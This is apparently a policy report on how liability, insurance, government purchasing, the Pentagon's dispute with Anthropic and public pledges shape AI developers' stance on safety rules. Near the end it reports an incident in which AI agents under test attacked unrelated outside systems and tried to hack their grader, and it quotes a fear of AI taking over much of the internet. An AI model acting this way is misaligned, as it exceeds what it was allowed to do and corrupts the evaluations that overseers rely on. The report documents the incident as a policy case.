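*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a version of the nuclear system for AI, with strict liability on the developer alone, compulsory insurance and a cap. It would set the cap well above what developers could be expected to pay, to avoid encouraging carelessness. That is sensible for deterrence, but it gives developers little reason to make concessions in exchange for the cap. The firm in the example would save nothing from a cap above $500 billion.

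The oil industry fought harder. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised a tanker owner's liability limit from $150 to $1,200 per ton of the ship's size and required double hulls on new tankers. It also let states impose unlimited liability. Shell announced that it would stop sending its own tankers to most American ports, and the main shipping insurers refused to provide the proof of cover the law required. New insurers provided it instead, and oil shipments continued. Oil companies paid for a large clean-up organisation, but they mainly sought lower liability limits and opposed the double-hull rule.

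The act removes an owner's liability cap if the spill results from gross negligence or from breaking a federal safety rule. This clause deserves copying because it gives owners a financial reason to follow safety rules even when no inspector is looking.

Vaccine makers wanted protection from lawsuits and largely got it. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine grew from almost none in the late 1970s to more than 200 in 1986. Several manufacturers left the market, and the price of a dose of the combined vaccine rose to about $11, including about $8 for legal costs. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved claims to a no-fault fund, financed by a small tax on each dose. Mostly at parents' urging, the act also required doctors and manufacturers to report injuries. Later research didn't support the claim that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage, so the suits had punished companies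 at least partly for harm they hadn't caused.

### European and American law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for money that the agent loses. JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. The directive also no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability, and a court may presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

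A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to win negligence claims over AI, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it was dropping the directive. Incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing before any product is on sale, have revived the subject. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei argues for a new law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree about such a law, so it is unlikely to pass soon.

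The United States has no federal law on AI liability, but plenty of proposals. They point in both directions.

| Proposal | Effect on developers |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate, 2025) | Treats AI systems as products and allows strict liability claims |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (Senate, 2026) | Makes developers and operators liable, also criminally, for hacking by their agents |
| CLAIM Act (House draft, 2026) | Makes it easier for third parties to sue |
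| RISE Act (Senate, 2025) | Gives immunity for some errors in exchange for disclosure |
| SB 813 (California, 2025) | Gives some immunity to companies that meet safety standards |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Shields developers from suits over catastrophes |

Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that the AI LEAD Act would apply to suits filed after it passed, even if the harm came earlier. Developers therefore already have some reason to prepare for it. The two bills from October 2026 are narrower. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the first as a response to hacking, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) covers Representative Lori Trahan's draft of the second.

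None of these proposals was close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September and none had reached the floor. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing new bills, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

The Trump administration likes liability but wants to rely on existing law. But few precedents establish who is liable when an agent causes harm, the developer or the customer who gave it instructions. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) cites legal experts who doubt that current cybersecurity and product law is strong enough. California has settled one small point. Since January 2026, defendants there can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted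 on its own.

### What the chatbot cases have changed

Most court decisions so far concern harm to individuals rather than catastrophes. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the company behind the chatbot he had been talking to. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that this is an early sign that courts will treat chatbots as products. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has ruled on the question. The parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, brought a similar case against OpenAI in August 2025.

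Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. In January 2026, OpenAI also joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a California ballot measure on child safety in AI.

This is some of the best evidence that liability can lead an AI developer to support rules, but bad publicity and the prospect of stricter state laws also pushed the company to support them. The evidence also comes from the kind of harm that liability handles best, with identifiable victims, many similar incidents and damages that the company can afford.

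### Insurers step back

Insurers can press for safety only if they offer cover, and many are withdrawing it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims by injured outsiders. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. State regulators have reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026).

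Insurers' retreat from covering AI is far from complete. Most of their policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), so customers are left to find out in court whether they are covered. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

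The insurance exclusions may lead developers to want a safety standard they can point to, because uninsured customers may demand proof that a model is safe. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* compares the current situation with the 2010s, when insurers were nervous about covering cyberattacks because they couldn't assess the risk. Start-ups are now trying to price AI risk as well, including the one that employs Trout, a researcher on AI insurance. But the exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. The Future of Life Institute complains that frontier developers write contracts that pass liability on to these customers, and its model bill would void such terms.

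### Immunity and buried evidence

One objection is that companies facing lawsuits lobby for immunity instead of safety rules. Illinois's SB 3444 is a good example. OpenAI publicly backed the bill in April 2026, after mainly opposing restrictive bills, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill would shield a developer from liability when its model contributes to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion of property damage, if the developer hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The Future of Life Institute would make developers strictly liable at almost the same thresholds.

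Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for serious harm to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. Two companies with similar products and exposure to lawsuits backed opposite approaches, so liability can't be the only factor in a developer's position.

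In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused AI companies of warning about extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told the two companies to stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. If Bessent and Sacks are right about what the companies want, it is close to the theory's prediction that developers will support public rules in exchange for less liability.

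The officials, however, present liability as a reason not to regulate. The AI critic Gary Marcus attacks this argument in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026). He supports liability but thinks it is pointless without suitable rules. Liability could therefore make politicians less likely to support public rules even while making developers more likely to support them.

Concealment may be harder to fix than lobbying. A memo that warns of a danger helps engineers, but it can also help anyone the model later injures to sue. Asbestos and tobacco companies hid what they knew for decades. A developer might run fewer tests, or route the results through its lawyers to keep them confidential. Strict liability reduces this temptation somewhat, because victims don't have to prove carelessness, but the memo would still matter for punitive damages. The European presumption of a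 defect also helps, since a company that withholds evidence can lose its case for doing so, but it doesn't address tests the company never ran.

The best reply to both worries is to grant immunity only to developers that meet certain conditions. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, the act would protect developers of tools used by professionals such as doctors, but only if they publish the tools' training data sources, test methods and known limits. SB 813 would rely on independent panels to certify companies, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the protection to harm from users' misuse. It also discusses a weaker version, in which courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless a victim proves otherwise.

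The weaker version is safer to start with, because it keeps some pressure on a company that technically meets a bad standard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket immunity, as the backstop that would give force to a developer's other duties. Who sets the standard matters even more. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would let a developer qualify through European requirements, an agreement with a federal agency, or protocols of its own. If the developer uses its own protocols, the public might give up its right to sue in return for a document that the company would have written anyway.

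### How soon liability could change developers' positions

Lawsuits over ordinary harms can bring changes quickly. Character.AI settled about 15 months after the first suit, and both chatbot companies changed their products sooner. A binding precedent takes longer, probably three to five years from filing to an appeal court's decision. A statute could come first. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but vaccine makers waited about seven years from the first wave of suits for a statute.

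A reasonable estimate is that in two to four years, AI developers will face clear enough liability to make serious concessions in exchange for relief from it. A major accident with an obvious culprit would shorten that. Insurance and shared cover would take longer, because insurers need a record of losses and developers would have to agree on what each one owes.

Liability is a fairly reliable way to win developers' support for rules on harms that are frequent and that they can afford to pay for, but a poor way for the largest harms. It could plausibly win their support for reporting duties, outside tests and child safety rules, which cost them much less than a long delay in releasing a model would. It is unlikely to win their support for a measure that costs more than their whole expected liability. Governments can get more in return for exemptions if they make the law clear before discussing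 them. SB 3444 would do the reverse, granting protection from suits while it is still unsettled whether developers would have to pay at all. Governments could also create a separate incentive by offering developers contracts instead of protection from suits.

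## Can government purchasing lead developers to accept safety rules?

A government that buys AI can attach safety conditions to the contract without passing a law. It hopes the developer will accept the conditions to win the sale, then follow them for its other customers too. The two decisions depend on different costs, so a government can get one without the other.

### When a condition spreads

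A developer accepts a condition if its profit on government sales exceeds the cost of meeting it. If *R* is the developer's total revenue, *s* is the government's share of it, *m* is the profit margin and *c* is the cost of the condition, the developer accepts when

*smR* > *c*

Imagine a developer with $50 billion in revenue and a 40% margin. Its yearly profit on government sales is

0.02 × 0.4 × $50 billion = $0.4 billion if the government's share is 2%

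0.20 × 0.4 × $50 billion = $4 billion if the share is 20%

Suppose the government wants outsiders to test every new model before release, and the tests cost $600 million a year. A developer can make all its customers wait for the results and lose some commercial sales, or it can spend another $300 million to keep a separate, tested version for the government.

| Yearly cost | Short wait (loses $0.1 billion in profit) | Long wait (loses $2 billion in profit) |
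|---|---|---|
| One tested version for everyone | $0.7 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Separate government version | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |

If the government's share is 2%, the developer gives up the government's business, because even the cheapest way to comply costs more than the $0.4 billion that business earns it. If the share is 20%, the developer complies whether the wait is short or long, but its other customers get tested models only if the wait is short. A bigger government budget can therefore get a developer to accept a condition, but it won't lead the developer to extend an expensive condition to other customers.

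Developers already keep separate versions of their models for government and commercial customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the equivalent safeguard only records risk scores.

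A developer can therefore easily limit conditions on filters or permitted uses to one customer. Conditions on the whole company should be more likely to affect its work for other customers too, because a developer can't easily protect its laboratories from thieves, or admit embedded evaluators, for the benefit of a single buyer.

### Sleeping computers and airbags

In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met Energy Star, a voluntary standard the Environmental Protection Agency had launched the year before. Agencies had 180 days to comply, with some exceptions. A computer qualified if it dropped to 30 watts or less when idle. Within a few years, most new computers and nearly all new monitors sold in the United States qualified.

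The federal government was the world's largest buyer of computer equipment, but it probably accounted for only a few per cent of the American market. That was enough because manufacturers could meet the condition at so little cost. Laptops already had power-saving circuits, and a manufacturer had no reason to run a second production line for computers that wasted electricity.

The order probably sped up a change that had already begun, since several large manufacturers had joined the programme before it and private customers also liked lower electricity bills. Many users switched the sleep function off, so the savings were smaller than one would expect from the sales figures.

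The airbag case is weaker. Carmakers had resisted airbags for over a decade when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag in the mid-1980s. Americans bought about 11 million new cars a year, so the order covered

5,000 / 11,000,000 ≈ 0.05%

of the market. Ford later offered the airbag to the public as an option, but it went on selling Tempos without one. Keeping two versions was evidently affordable.

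Regulation explains most of what followed. In July 1984 the Department of Transportation had told carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with 1987 models. Chrysler made driver's airbags standard in its American-built cars around 1990, and in 1991 Congress voted to require airbags in all new cars. The GSA's order contributed evidence that an ordinary family car could have an airbag, and experience of how airbags performed on the road.

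A government could use AI purchases in the same way. For example, the chip industry called location tracking "untested", and a government could test it by ordering tracked chips for its own data centres. The government would need a willing supplier but not a large share of the market.

### What governments ask for when they buy AI

American rules on how federal agencies use and buy AI come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, which issued two memoranda on the subject in April 2025. Agencies must test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and monitor it afterwards. They may pass some of these duties on to sellers through contracts.

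A third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require that language models be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memorandum makes sellers disclose how they built and modified their models but doesn't ban any. It also exempts the Pentagon's national security systems.

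In March 2026 the GSA proposed a much more demanding contract clause, which includes safety conditions that a regulator might want. Subject to Inquiry (2026), a legal blog, reports that sellers would have to disclose security incidents within 72 hours, and that the government could test a system for safety at any time without revealing how it did so. But the draft would also require developers to allow their systems to be used for any "lawful Government purpose", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts reads it as prohibiting sellers from keeping their own safety restrictions. The government could therefore learn more about a model's dangers under a contract that leaves the developer less able to limit them.

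European terms are milder. The European Commission has supported model contract clauses, updated in March 2025, that commit sellers of high-risk AI to risk management, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity, but public bodies can choose whether to use them. Under British guidance, departments should assess an AI system's likely effects before buying it. The clauses and the guidance mostly concern the system being sold, not how a frontier developer trains its models or protects their weights.

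### The government's share of revenue

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The agreement was therefore worth about

$0.1 billion / $47 billion ≈ 0.2%

of revenue. Sales to other agencies would raise the government's share, though perhaps not by much, since both Anthropic and OpenAI offered their models to federal agencies for a nominal $1 in August 2025. The developers presumably wanted later contracts and political goodwill more than immediate profit.

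The government has much more influence over companies that sell to it. When the Pentagon threatened to stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic, the company estimated that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. Those contractors bought Claude for their own reasons, but they couldn't afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

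### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were only written terms, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model or block forbidden uses. The Pentagon accepted the terms and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

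In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" term. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

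Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

Anthropic sued under two different laws and got opposite results. A district court in California ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising it. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could make its contractors boycott one. It also doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after the formal decision, a senior Pentagon official had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

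On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't alter a model already in the Pentagon's systems, but the majority replied that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. They read the law as covering such a risk even if the company's motives are good. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

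The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

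The Pentagon was reasonably concerned about relying on Anthropic. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the administration, argues that armed forces can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. An Anthropic executive had reportedly alarmed officials by asking a contractor about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, though Amodei later assured them that the company had no objection. The Pentagon's concern is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't justify cutting Anthropic off from customers whose work has nothing to do with defence.

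The dispute is mixed evidence that purchasing can change what developers do. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in ordinary bargaining, but it kept the last two under the threats that followed, which were far more expensive for the company. The profit inequality explains the refusal only if *c* includes more than money, since Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers, which Hegseth said had never raised such concerns.

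Competition between suppliers would also help a government that wanted stronger safeguards, as long as at least one good developer was willing to provide them. The appeals court's ruling might help too. If a supplier's motives don't matter, a future administration could try to use the 2018 law to exclude a developer whose weak security let outsiders tamper with its models. That use would be closer to the law's original purpose than the case against Anthropic.

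But the dispute probably makes developers more cautious about relying on government customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that the conflict could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. A developer that expects each administration to demand different safeguards has a reason to keep its government version separate, in which case the government's conditions would not spread to its other products.

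### Quick to impose and easy to reverse

Purchasing rules can take effect within months. The Energy Star order gave agencies 180 days, and OMB's rules on unbiased AI gave them about three months. Seven weeks passed between Hegseth's January order and the break with Anthropic. A condition that developers can meet with existing methods, such as reporting incidents, could reach all the main suppliers within a year. Conditions that require new technology or trained evaluators would take longer.

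A new administration can replace purchasing rules just as quickly, which makes them unreliable. The Biden administration issued detailed rules for buying AI in the autumn of 2024, and the Trump administration replaced them about six months later. The memorandum on unbiased AI expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Energy Star purchasing lasted partly because Congress wrote it into law in 2005, but by then it was cheap and uncontroversial.

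Agencies also have to learn which contract terms work. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the agencies it examined, including the Pentagon and the GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which testing requirements to include.

Commercial demand may be the bigger limit on governments' influence. The investment research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A government whose AI budget only doubled in that time would have lost influence. Governments could offset some of this loss by agreeing on common terms, since hospitals, schools and local authorities buy AI too, not just armies. Until they do, purchasing can probably win modest conditions, such as incident reports and better security for model weights, but not a long delay in releasing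 a profitable model.

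## What has moved developers' positions on safety rules so far?

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed a call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI progress. The cause of this change matters because governments can apply some pressures deliberately but can only wait for others.

### From fighting state laws to calling for a slowdown

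In 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that an agency license powerful models, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI also wanted federal rules to replace state ones. The House then passed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Amodei opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In September, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI had asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of state requirements.

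Both sides also put money into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million and wants a single, light national standard. Meta set up its own campaign groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Brockman and Anthropic were funding opposite sides months before OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to agree.

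The White House mostly sided with the opponents of regulation. In March 2026, it proposed a framework that would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to the AI policy database AGORA (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that in May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models because he thought it might threaten America's lead. The version he signed in June kept the reviews voluntary.

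In the same month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. Anthropic said it would support a pause, but only if several leading developers in more than one country stopped under the same conditions. OpenAI answered that democratic governments, not any one company, should decide the pace of development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine.

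Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay calling on companies to slow the improvement of their models. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", and that Altman told staff OpenAI was considering a slowdown. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed with Amodei within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

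Musk's agreement is weak evidence that his position changed, because he had warned about AI for years and had supported a tougher California bill in 2024. Altman's agreement is stronger evidence of a change, since he had recently argued against strict rules.

### What Amodei asks for and what Anthropic has promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

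On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) and Parekh describe the details.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes redacted risk reports |
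| Testing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block training or release | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier developer | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much better model can help build its successors | Waits 14 days |
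| Pacing | No training or release above set capability levels without matching gains in safety | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

According to Parekh, Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Still, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following.

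The 14-day wait is much less impressive. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a blog post by a Swedish mathematician, supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop. The total delay would be

6 × 14 = 84 days under Anthropic's own rule

6 × 60 = 360 to 6 × 90 = 540 days under the proposed law

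Even these figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Häggström thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

These proposals go well beyond what Anthropic used to want. In June, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had so far focused on policies that would keep options open or give the world better information. The November proposal would let a government stop Anthropic from training a model.

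### The White House Accord

The industry's joint response was much milder. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

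*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea for the pledge while talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. The text contained no penalties or timeline, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

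In early December, the companies agreed to a set of deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could therefore meet the December deadline for auditing by signing a contract with an auditor.

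The accord shows that outside auditing is acceptable to companies that disagree about almost everything else, but it doesn't limit how fast they can train and release models.

### Which pressures fit the record?

Amodei said he changed position in September because of AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and because of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. During OpenAI's tests of unreleased models, a large group of AI agents attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, including Hugging Face's. Citing an investigation by METR, Amodei said that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and that the group tried to hack the program that graded its work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

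The hacking incident is the best explanation for OpenAI's change in position. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. After the breach became public, OpenAI delayed a major product and considered slowing down. The harm and the outside scrutiny came together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

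Anthropic had raised the idea of a conditional pause in June, before METR reported on the incident, and its argument then was about AI-driven research. That concern also fits the form of Anthropic's proposals. If AI speeds up AI research, the first developer to use a better model gains more from it, so a developer loses more by waiting alone. A company worried about this would probably accept a long wait for everyone but only a short one for itself, as Anthropic did. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and competitors. However, investors didn't seem to mind the November announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although one day's price is weak evidence.

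Fear of harsher laws explains the accord better than it explains Amodei's essays. The companies signed five weeks before midterm elections in which AI was an issue, and their promise to police themselves gave politicians a reason not to legislate. The White House task force that later negotiated the deadlines was set up partly to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Amodei, however, asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, while a company that mainly feared tough laws would ask for a weak federal law that overrides the states.

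The threat from Congress is also weaker than the election result suggests. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation and that a veto-proof bipartisan majority was unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing that voters were unhappy about AI. Public opinion probably influences companies mostly through politicians, and there is little evidence of a more direct effect.

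Employees may influence developers' positions more than voters do. Days before Amodei's September essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, but it is plausible because a few researchers are so valuable to the industry. Liability can't easily explain the timing of the shift in developers' positions, because it hadn't become much clearer by September.

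### Does a slowdown mostly help the leader?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei probably believes what he writes, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf's argument is a version of the regulatory-capture objection that companies shape rules to suit themselves and then win over the people who enforce them.

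Much of the package would help Anthropic. Mandatory evaluators would require little change from it because it already has them. Stricter export controls and a crackdown on distillation would protect its lead over Chinese developers. A waiting period for everyone would stop rivals from overtaking it while it waited. The 14-day rule is different because it covers only models that advance the frontier. A follower that copied the rule could catch up without waiting, so the leading company would bear most of the burden.

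Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is harder to answer. He cites advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. An evaluator who sits beside those employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He thinks bank supervision works because the government sends the supervisors and can impose heavy fines.

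In November, Amodei agreed that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since one company's defection could endanger the public. He wants the law to require evaluators, and he wants the government to license outside testers. OpenAI also holds that governments should set the rules. These positions answer the charge that the companies only want to regulate themselves, but they don't solve the problem of evaluators who hope to be hired by the companies they evaluate. American banking law offers a partial remedy by barring senior examiners from taking a paid job at a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the government. AI legislation could copy that rule and fund evaluators through a levy on all developers.

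### Chips, clouds and open weights

Differences within the industry explain some of these positions. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so a slower race could reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the September slowdown but helped organise an accord that does not slow any developer down. Nvidia changed its position on export compliance only when a smuggling scandal and pending laws threatened it.

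Limits on training directly burden frontier developers, but these developers also have the most to gain from a rule that binds their rivals. Cloud companies earn money when developers rent more computing power, and rules on who may rent it would give them new duties. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud companies, attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. Both also build their own models and own stakes in other developers, so it is hard to tell why they did not sign.

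Publishers of open-weight models have the most to lose from Amodei's second principle. They can't repair a model's safeguards after release, so a cautious regulator would probably block their models more often. Many of the leading publishers are Chinese and have signed none of these pledges. Agreement among American developers is therefore weak evidence that the companies most affected would accept the same rules.

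### Signs of a lasting change

Developers have reversed their positions on safety rules before. Altman supported licensing for less than two years. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train a more dangerous model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Both reversals came as competition grew, and it is still growing.

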